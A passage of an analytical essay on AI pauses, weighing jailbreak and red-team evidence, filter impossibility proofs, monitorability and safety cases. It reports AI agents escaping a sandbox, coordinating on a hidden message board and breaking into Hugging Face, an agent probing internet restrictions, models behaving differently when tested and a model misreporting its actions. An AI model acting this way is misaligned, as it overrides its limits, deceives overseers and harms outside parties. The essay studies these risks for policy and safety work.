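Bostrom warns that a pause could "calcify" into a permanent ban, and suggests two ways this could happen without anybody intending it. First, people tend to put far more weight on immediate costs than on distant ones, so governments might postpone resuming AI development each time the agreed date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but keeps putting off the first step. Second, even if everyone were consistent, if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them might reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades.

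He thinks competition would probably prevent such endless postponement where several developers or states can act separately. The danger is greater when one body controls the timing for everyone. A leading developer's voluntary pause ends once a competitor catches up, but a government ban can last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that treats superintelligence as shameful in itself. A tightly enforced international ban is the hardest to escape because development can't continue elsewhere. MIRI's draft treaty would carry more risk of endless postponement than any of the company frameworks.

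Stopping too early could also make it harder to stop later. Bostrom expects that if governments halted work on a system that turned out to be harmless, people might regard the halt as pointless and resist the next one. A stop at the wrong capability level could use up the public support needed for a stop at a more dangerous level. This is a reason to choose the level carefully, but it doesn't favour waiting for certainty, which might come only after the harm.

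These mechanisms are possible, though Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are. They are still much easier to guard against than the loss of a model's weights. Governments could make it a condition of the stop that independent scientists report every two years on whether the danger has fallen, and that governments then vote in public on whether to keep the stop. If it continued unless the vote lifted it, a deadlock between governments would not restart dangerous work. However, a deadlock could keep a needless ban in force, so the default should depend on which mistake would do more damage at the capability level in question.

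## Whether safeguards can be shown to hold against human attackers

Much of the case for waiting before an irreversible choice depends on what can be learned in the meantime, and the obvious way to learn whether safeguards work is to test them. For misuse by people, the usual test is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, but if the testers find no weakness, there may still be one that other testers, different methods or more time would have revealed.

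### Why repeated attempts favour the attacker

Repeated attempts to get past a safeguard add up in the same way as yearly chances of theft. If each independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each attempt to break a safeguard has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who makes only 100 attempts on the same safeguard has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Even a long run of tests without a failure can only put an upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds, and that limit applies only to attempts like the ones tested.

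Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% is only an illustration. The formula gives too low a figure for an attacker who learns from each refusal, and too high a figure for one who keeps trying variants of an idea that doesn't work. If one attacker in a thousand knew a method that always worked and the other 999 knew nothing useful, the average success rate would still be 0.1%, but almost every attacker would fail all 1,000 times, at least until the successful one published the method.

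Testers look above all for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned. Once someone finds one, later requests may succeed almost every time, so the safeguards' average failure rate before the discovery is a poor guide to the danger afterward.

### What Astra's refusal rate measures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time in cyber jailbreak tests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of prompts aimed at getting past the refusals of GPT models, then counted how often each tested model refused to give unsafe help. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

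A score on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. An attacker who gets a refusal tries something else, and one who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and ignore the ones that failed. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also calls for some caution, because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. However, OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers it uses in production, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, so the product customers use should be harder to break than the model in the test. The 91.5% therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on a real attacker's chances.

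*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested both models against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three other models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that changed their strategy over several turns. It counted the defence as successful only if Astra gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is much closer to how a determined attacker behaves. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

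The company gives exact figures for repeated attempts at a related attack, prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file to divert an AI agent that reads it. The security company Gray Swan estimated that 15 attempts at each scenario would give a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would rise to about 45% over 100.

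Before release, OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks, with access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips. The searches found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private red-teaming firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Those criteria required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help without making the model much worse at the task.

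This is a serious testing programme, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it proves the safeguards hold. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It therefore agrees with advocates of an unconditional stop that nobody can show the safeguards to be unbreakable, but they disagree about whether making them hard to break is good enough.

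### How long experts take to get through

The most informative outside tests come from UK AISI, which reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) described this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

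In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, put the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours. Protection also varies within a single model. Davies reported that, for one of the models, his team took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to companies' deliberate investment in protecting against a narrow set of dangers. More capable models were barely more resistant, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation, so a developer can't expect safeguards to improve by themselves as its models do.

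In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute's experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

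According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of A100-class computing to search for universal jailbreaks in the model. Finding new jailbreaks in every round, despite the repairs, is evidence that many weaknesses remained.

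Expert hours measure only part of the effort an attack takes, since much of the work can be automated. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team using software to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous request, until it complied. But a well-funded attacker can buy the computing time. The 6 hours for GPT-5.5 are also no clear improvement on the 7 hours that Davies reported in 2025, although the models and the types of request were different.

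A cheaper attack produced different results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models using several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cyberattacks, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one.

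| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks; $58 for every area tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6, although AISI had found several in the same family of models shortly before. The results are compatible because OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported, and FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit of mostly familiar techniques. For some models, FAR.AI found that real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI rightly calls its result "not a certificate of safety". The leaderboard alone might have led readers to conclude that nobody could break GPT-5.6.

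The conditional rule for level C requires a model's safeguards to withstand 3,000 hours of attack, and GPT-5.5's lasted six hours. Astra's might do better, but the evidence from AISI is strong enough to conclude that nobody can currently show that a leading model's safeguards will hold against skilled, persistent attackers.

### What the impossibility results rule out

One possible safeguard is a filter, a program outside the model that reads what users send or what the model writes and blocks anything forbidden. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave mathematical reasons to doubt that any such filter can be perfect.

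In one result, they assume that a model can follow any instruction to encode its answer, and that the user may know a code that the filter can't decode. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden answer in code, so the filter would have to block every answer to avoid missing a forbidden one. They also cite Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. As they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

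Their other argument is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. A malicious program may consist of functions that each have ordinary uses, and the user can ask for them in separate conversations. A filter that checks one answer at a time would have no basis for blocking any of them. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI considers users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products.

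But the user has to know how to divide the task and put the parts back together. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of obtaining a forbidden text one letter at a time. The letters are harmless, but the user would have to know the text already to arrange them, and so would learn nothing. Splitting a task therefore helps a professional who lacks a few pieces much more than a beginner who doesn't know what the pieces are.

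In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters weaker than the model they guard. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a chosen amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally assume, somebody could design a model that has time to solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt and follow the harmful instructions inside. A filter that has much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell that prompt from an innocent one.

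The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is reasonable. Developers want filters that cost much less to run than the model, and it would be unclear whether anyone could trust a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model, in settings where it is hard to tell from an answer whether it is harmful.

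Ball and colleagues prove that some possible models have no adequate filter, but not that Astra or any other existing model is one of them. They concede that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses which look artificial have often turned out to be real. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical oddity in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show how often a filter on a real model would fail.

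The two papers show that no general method can build a perfect outside filter. Filters that stop most attacks may still be possible, and Glukhov and colleagues note that a developer could get a guarantee by limiting a model to a short list of approved inputs and answers, though the model would lose most of its usefulness. The proofs don't cover safeguards that examine a model's internal calculations. OpenAI uses one of these for Astra's higher-risk uses: if the patterns inside the model suggest that it is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while another program checks it. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee such methods either, but they don't prove it. The theory therefore supports calling a guarantee permanently impossible only if it rests on outside filters alone. The evidence on safeguards as a whole supports the weaker claim that no one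 can guarantee them today.

### Safeguards that only have to slow attackers down

Defenders of a conditional stop can accept all of this and reply that safeguards don't need to be perfect. OpenAI wrote that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse", so it uses several for GPT-5.6. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat the problem as one of computer security, where perfect protection is often impossible and people manage the danger by controlling access and monitoring users.

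Layers of protection make an attack more expensive, and a rise from $58 to more than $14,000 would put off many petty criminals. Failed attempts also give the developer a chance to identify the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, as before, and a 1% chance of getting the attacker banned. Someone who keeps going until one of these happens will succeed with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 1),

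or about 9%, however many attempts they are prepared to make. Without bans, 1,000 attempts would have given them a 63% chance.

But this holds only if a ban removes the attacker. Someone with ten accounts would have about a 61% chance of succeeding, nearly as high as without any bans, and the distillers that Anthropic reported had 24,000 accounts. With ten separate attackers using one account each, the chance that at least one succeeds would also be about 61%. The effectiveness of a ban therefore depends on how well the developer can find out who its customers are.

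Repairs help as well. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and OpenAI has a rapid-response programme that investigates new ones around the clock. If the company usually closed a jailbreak within a week, a criminal group that needed the model for six months would have to keep finding others. (None of this works for open-weight models.)

This reply is convincing for many kinds of harm. It depends, though, on the developer noticing the misuse before the attacker has finished.

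### One success or many

Suppose an attacker has succeeded once, and before each further success the developer has a fixed chance of noticing and shutting the attacker out for good. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting everything they need, using invented detection rates.

| Successes the attacker needs | If the developer has a 5% chance of stopping the attacker each time | If the chance is 20% |
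|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 81% | 41% |
| 20 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 8% | Less than 0.01% |

Even mediocre monitoring can be very effective against an attacker who needs many successes. But monitoring after the event is too late to help if a single success is enough, so safeguards must prevent the first one.

OpenAI relies on this reasoning for biology. It is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer because it thinks someone trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems. That is plausible for a beginner, but an expert stuck on one step might need only one answer, and banning the account afterwards would be too late. A universal jailbreak could also give a beginner all 20 answers, so the need for many answers protects people only if the monitoring works independently of the safeguard that the jailbreak defeated.

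A model at level C could contribute both to harm that builds up over many attacks and to harm that a single attack could cause. A gang that breaks into hospitals has to succeed separately at each one, so safeguards that halve the number of break-ins prevent roughly half the damage, and an occasional failure is tolerable. But one of the catastrophes OpenAI considers in its planning for Astra is an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software. Once it starts spreading, such an attack no longer depends on the model, so completing one might be enough to cause the catastrophe.

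Producing that single attack through OpenAI's servers would take a long time and leave a long record, which gives monitors more chances to notice it. Astra's attack on the hardened browser took 29 hours, without human guidance and with up to 64 sub-agents available. The build it broke into lacked some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. It is unclear whether monitors would recognise such a project in time, however, because the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks, and an attacker could spread the work over several accounts.

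For harms that require many successful attacks, the argument from unverifiable safeguards supports at most a conditional stop, in which the developer has to show that attacks are expensive and that it detects them quickly. Testers can measure both. For harms that require only one successful attack, the developer would have to show that nobody who tries will ever succeed. No red-team result comes close to showing that, so a rule withholding the ability from the public, however well the filters work, would be reasonable.

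Such a rule would apply to access, not to training. Apart from a thief or a disloyal employee, a human attacker can misuse a closed model only if the developer lets outsiders use it. OpenAI already restricts access in part by reserving Astra's advanced cyber abilities for vetted users. Defenders use demonstration attacks to check whether a weakness is real. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such an attack on a known type of flaw under its standard safeguards, and 92% for members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access scheme for defenders. A criminal who took over a member's account could get much of the ability without a jailbreak. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security, but it can't rule out a member being bribed.

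## Whether safeguards can be shown to hold against a more capable model

Vetting customers does not protect against a model that breaks the rules by itself. OpenAI had never released the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so this danger starts with training and internal use. It is also harder to test for than misuse by people, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Even an accurate result may not hold for the next, more capable model. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which works only while the reasoning stays readable.

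### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness matters most if models often recognise tests and behave differently when they do. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, studied both possibilities with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from a user. The rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

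A simple model shows how far this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of

*m* × (1 − *a*).

If a model recognises 20.6% of tests and behaves well in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.3%, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 95% of tests, the same measurement means a true rate of 20%. If it recognises every test, testers will see no misbehaviour, whatever the true rate is. A recognition rate of 20.6% therefore doesn't make testing useless, but a tenfold rise within one training run is worrying. Researchers also usually detect awareness by reading a model's reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it there.

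A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better. In July, some OpenAI agents taking a very difficult hacking test found documents describing how it was scored, and concluded that a correct answer would not be enough. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer. They were wrong about the scoring, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. An agent in a later training run guessed that its task came from a public test of web searching, and went looking for the answers. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that a model always behaves worse outside the test.

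In guidelines of 29 September, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The rule is sensible as long as developers can measure this recognition, but it gives no protection against a model that recognises a test without showing it in its reasoning.

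### Whether good results carry over to the next model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September, did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive, wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

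This case supports both sides. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, as defenders of a conditional stop say good tests will. But a developer has to repeat its tests for each new model, and a model that misreports its own actions makes those tests harder to trust.

OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models, and hopes this will allow safeguards "to scale with model capability". However, the defending models would have to be trustworthy. In July, some agents had qualms about attacking Hugging Face but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling them to. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Capable models can evidently resist a group that is misbehaving, but a security plan depends on them doing so almost every time.

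### When the reasoning stops being readable

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat" before cheating is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

The July agents were very monitorable by this standard. While using someone else's login details to attack Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." A monitor could have flagged that sentence without understanding the attack.

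OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Altman and Brockman write that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable", and they therefore want the first shared capability threshold to depend on monitorability. Their argument is similar to one for an unconditional stop, because it implies that a safeguard developers rely on today gets weaker as the danger grows.

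Training can make the problem worse. If a program that scores a model's work also penalises it for writing down a plan to cheat, the model can improve its score by cheating without writing the plan down. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. That removes one incentive for concealment, but a more capable model may need to write down less of its thinking to complete the same task.

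Classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity can partly substitute for monitoring what it writes, because they don't need the model to put its plans into words. OpenAI runs such classifiers at every token and passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The whole monitoring system adds about 20% to the computation it covers. But classifiers usually need training on known examples of misbehaviour, so they may miss new kinds.

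Developers could also easily overlook a loss of monitorability. If a monitor raises no alerts for a month, the model may be behaving well, or the monitor may no longer be able to interpret what it monitors. To tell the difference, developers have to deliberately make the model misbehave in some trials and count how many the monitor catches. They would need to repeat this for every new model, and a model that recognised the trials could invalidate the results.

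### The July break-in as a test of containment

The Center for Human-Compatible AI raised the problem of how to find out, without giving a system the opportunity to escape, whether it would try. In 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents that opportunity, and many of them took it.

OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what a model's actions can affect. It had tested and validated the sandbox, and believed that the agents in the hacking test couldn't reach the internet and that agents with separate tasks couldn't communicate. But as the company explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox let them access. They set up a message board, shared discoveries and got online.

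The company had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, during training, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and the security team repaired and rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been using it for. When testing resumed on 8 July, the agents rebuilt their message board and reached the internet again the same day.

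The agents then broke into Hugging Face, took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, while the agents were attacking its internal systems, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

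Much of this was a management failure. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The people who saw the early signs didn't get the message to the people handling the July outage. A better-run company with the same technology might have stopped the agents in May. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about how far to trust a company's own assurances than about what is technically impossible.

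The failure of the sandbox is more serious for anyone who hopes to verify containment, because OpenAI had checked the sandbox and still didn't know about the flaws that the agents found. A model that is better than its testers at finding flaws will sometimes find one in whatever contains it, and a model at level C has this ability by definition.

OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public product. Even a small rate can be too high when many agents are running, because the small chances add up. In July, the agents shared what they found, so one agent's success helped the rest.

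### The escape of 20 September

By the time of the next escape, OpenAI had tightened its security and written a safety case for the training run involved. Its two stated assumptions were that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that an agent tested its network access after its searches failed and found a gap in the restrictions. It asked a public chatbot for the capital of France, got the right answer and sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to reach more of the internet. The agent did this even though the scoring used in training already penalised such behaviour.

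The second assumption held. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. But the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and the company's staff became unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The harm was far smaller than in July, and the monitoring was far better. The safety case also helped because OpenAI had written down what it was relying on and could see at once that the argument no longer held. OpenAI stopped training that model for good and halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. However, it had already been relying on an argument with a false assumption to justify training the model, two months after an escape through a different gap.

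### What OpenAI changed

The halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI used teams of its own agents to attack its research systems and found vulnerabilities "in almost every one" of the remaining connected services, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these vulnerabilities and resumed training on 1 October, with no live internet access for its most advanced models.

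OpenAI drew some comfort from the exercise because its agents reportedly found no easy way to get online that they could also have hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That finding doesn't rule out harder routes, which a more capable model might find easy.

Outside reviewers have not confirmed everything OpenAI reports about its safeguards. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

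In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which addresses the failure to stop the September run. Every research job must get permission from this central system before a model produces more output, and the system can withdraw permission at any time. Output ends within 35 seconds of a withdrawal, whether or not the job obeys. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down. This design is sound because an agent that interfered with the system would be more likely to cut itself off than to free itself.

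The 35 seconds count only from the decision to stop, though. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response could therefore take just over an hour and still meet the company's targets. Control Room also couldn't stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results of Control Room and no figures on false alarms.

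### Why a replay proves less than a fresh trial

OpenAI also ran its new monitoring system on the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

| Event | From escape to alert | From alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| July incident, counted from the escape of 8 July | 11 days | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day |
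| Replay of the July incident | About 30 minutes | Not tested |
| Escape of 20 September | Within 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |

The replay is good evidence that monitoring could have prevented the break-in, but it gives little reason to expect that monitoring will prevent the next one. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the July incident, so it was testing them on a case they were partly designed to catch.

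A recording also can't show how a model would react to the monitor. The monitor wasn't running when the July agents acted, so they didn't have to hide from it, and they wrote many of their plans down in plain English. A live model that knew about the monitor might write less, act more slowly or try to disable it.

OpenAI had replayed recorded sessions before, when it restored access to its model for long tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That result has the same limitations, and it comes from a small set of cases.

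The September escape was a new, unplanned trial. It was stronger evidence for the monitors than the replay was, because they caught something new. It also revealed that the automatic stop failed, which no replay could have shown because a recording has nothing to stop. The most useful evidence would come from many planned trials in which outside testers tried to get a live model past the monitors and published the misses and false alarms as well as the successes.

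### What computability theory rules out

Some people think better trials will never be enough, because verifying a sufficiently capable program is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

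Suppose somebody had a procedure that could decide whether any given program will harm people. Take any harmless program *P*, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *P*.
2. If *P* finishes, do something harmful.

The new program does harm if *P* finishes and does none if *P* runs forever. The harm-checking procedure would therefore show whether *P* finishes. Since *P* could be any program, the procedure would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so it can't exist.

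The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. Many individual programs are easy to verify as harmless, such as one that adds two numbers, prints the result and stops. A regulator could also refuse every system that nobody had proved safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the regulator would wrongly refuse some harmless systems.

Turing's difficulty does not arise in the same form for current AI models. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and the developer can limit the number of tokens, so it is certain to finish. The obstacles to verifying it are practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can try them all. Nobody has a definition of harm precise enough for a proof, either. Like Rice's theorem, which Glukhov and colleagues applied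 to filters, the general result doesn't identify any real system that is impossible to verify, so the case for a stop with no foreseeable end needs a different argument.

### Whether safety cases and staged tests are enough

OpenAI responds to these doubts by saying that several imperfect kinds of evidence can together make a good argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from industries in which failure can kill people. They usually support a decision to deploy a system, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, which matters because a model can escape before anyone deploys it.

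OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. According to its November post, a model must undergo a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the product. The safeguards are layered so that if one fails, another should catch the problem.

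This is a much better system than OpenAI had in July. A staged process lets a developer learn about a model before its mistakes can do much damage, and OpenAI has shown it will cancel a release. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, doesn't know whether its plan for safety cases would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice.

But OpenAI itself calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft engineer can rely on a new wing obeying the same physics as the last one, but a developer training the most capable model so far doesn't know which abilities it will acquire. Pachocki admits as much about the next range of perplexity.

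The stages also come too late for part of the danger, because a model acquires new abilities during training, the first stage. The developer therefore has to approve the containment before it knows what the model will be able to do. Testing partly trained versions can reduce this problem, and OpenAI recommends using them to attack the sandboxes. If abilities grow gradually, a sandbox that withstands today's version by a wide margin will probably withstand next week's, but this reasoning fails if abilities jump suddenly.

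### What a safety case would have to show at a new level

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that will be better at finding software flaws than any before it. The developer can't base its safety case on the record of earlier models, because the new model's greater skill could let it defeat the safeguards.

An argument that containment will hold would have to cover flaws that nobody has found yet. While the sandbox is connected to other services, no developer can plausibly claim that no such flaws exist, because OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every service they attacked. Physically disconnecting the computers would strengthen the argument by leaving far fewer escape routes to check. However, the model could still influence the people who read its output, and it would be much less useful.

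The developer would have to measure how often the monitoring catches deliberate misbehaviour by the new model itself, including when the model is trying to hide it. The developer would also have to show either that the model can't recognise a test or that it behaves the same when it does. Nobody has a reliable way to establish this for a model that doesn't write out its suspicion that it is being tested.

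The case also needs evidence that the layers fail independently. If a sandbox fails in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 1% of escapes, both fail in 0.01% of runs when the failures are unrelated. But if the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox also lets it hide its actions from the monitor, the figure could be close to 1%. This is a realistic concern because the vulnerability that METR and Redwood found could have hidden hundreds of actions.

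Finally, the developer would have to show that it can respond faster than the model can do serious harm. In July it would have had more than a day to respond. A model that needed 20 minutes to break into another company would be finished before the staff had decided whether the alarm was real. An automatic stop would help, provided the monitor rarely raised false alarms and the stop worked, unlike the one in September.

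No developer has published a safety case that meets these requirements. For a model more capable than any earlier one, this is a good reason to forbid internal use with tools and network connections, even if the developer offers every safeguard OpenAI has now. The case against training on disconnected computers is weaker, because containment depends much less on software that the model might get around. Research on such a model could also produce better ways to interpret and test it, although someone could steal its weights.

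## Whether the remaining risk can be given an upper limit

A developer might be able to show that its safeguards rarely fail, even if it can't show that they will always hold. If the chance of catastrophe were below one in a billion a year, few people would want to stop AI development. The case for an unconditional stop therefore also depends on premise 4, that nobody can defend an upper limit on the remaining risk.

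### How many trials a limit takes

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and it never fails. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is about

3/*n*,

which statisticians call the 95% upper limit. The Canadian statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical article, recommends it to every practising surgeon, because an operation that has harmed none of its first *n* patients may still harm a later one.

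An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million requires about 3 million. One failure in 30,000 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

These limits are per trial. If customers give a model a million tasks a year, and any of them could end in catastrophe, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per task still allows an average of up to 100 catastrophes a year. To show that the yearly chance is below 1%, testers would need a limit of about 1 in 100 million per task, which would require about 300 million clean trials.

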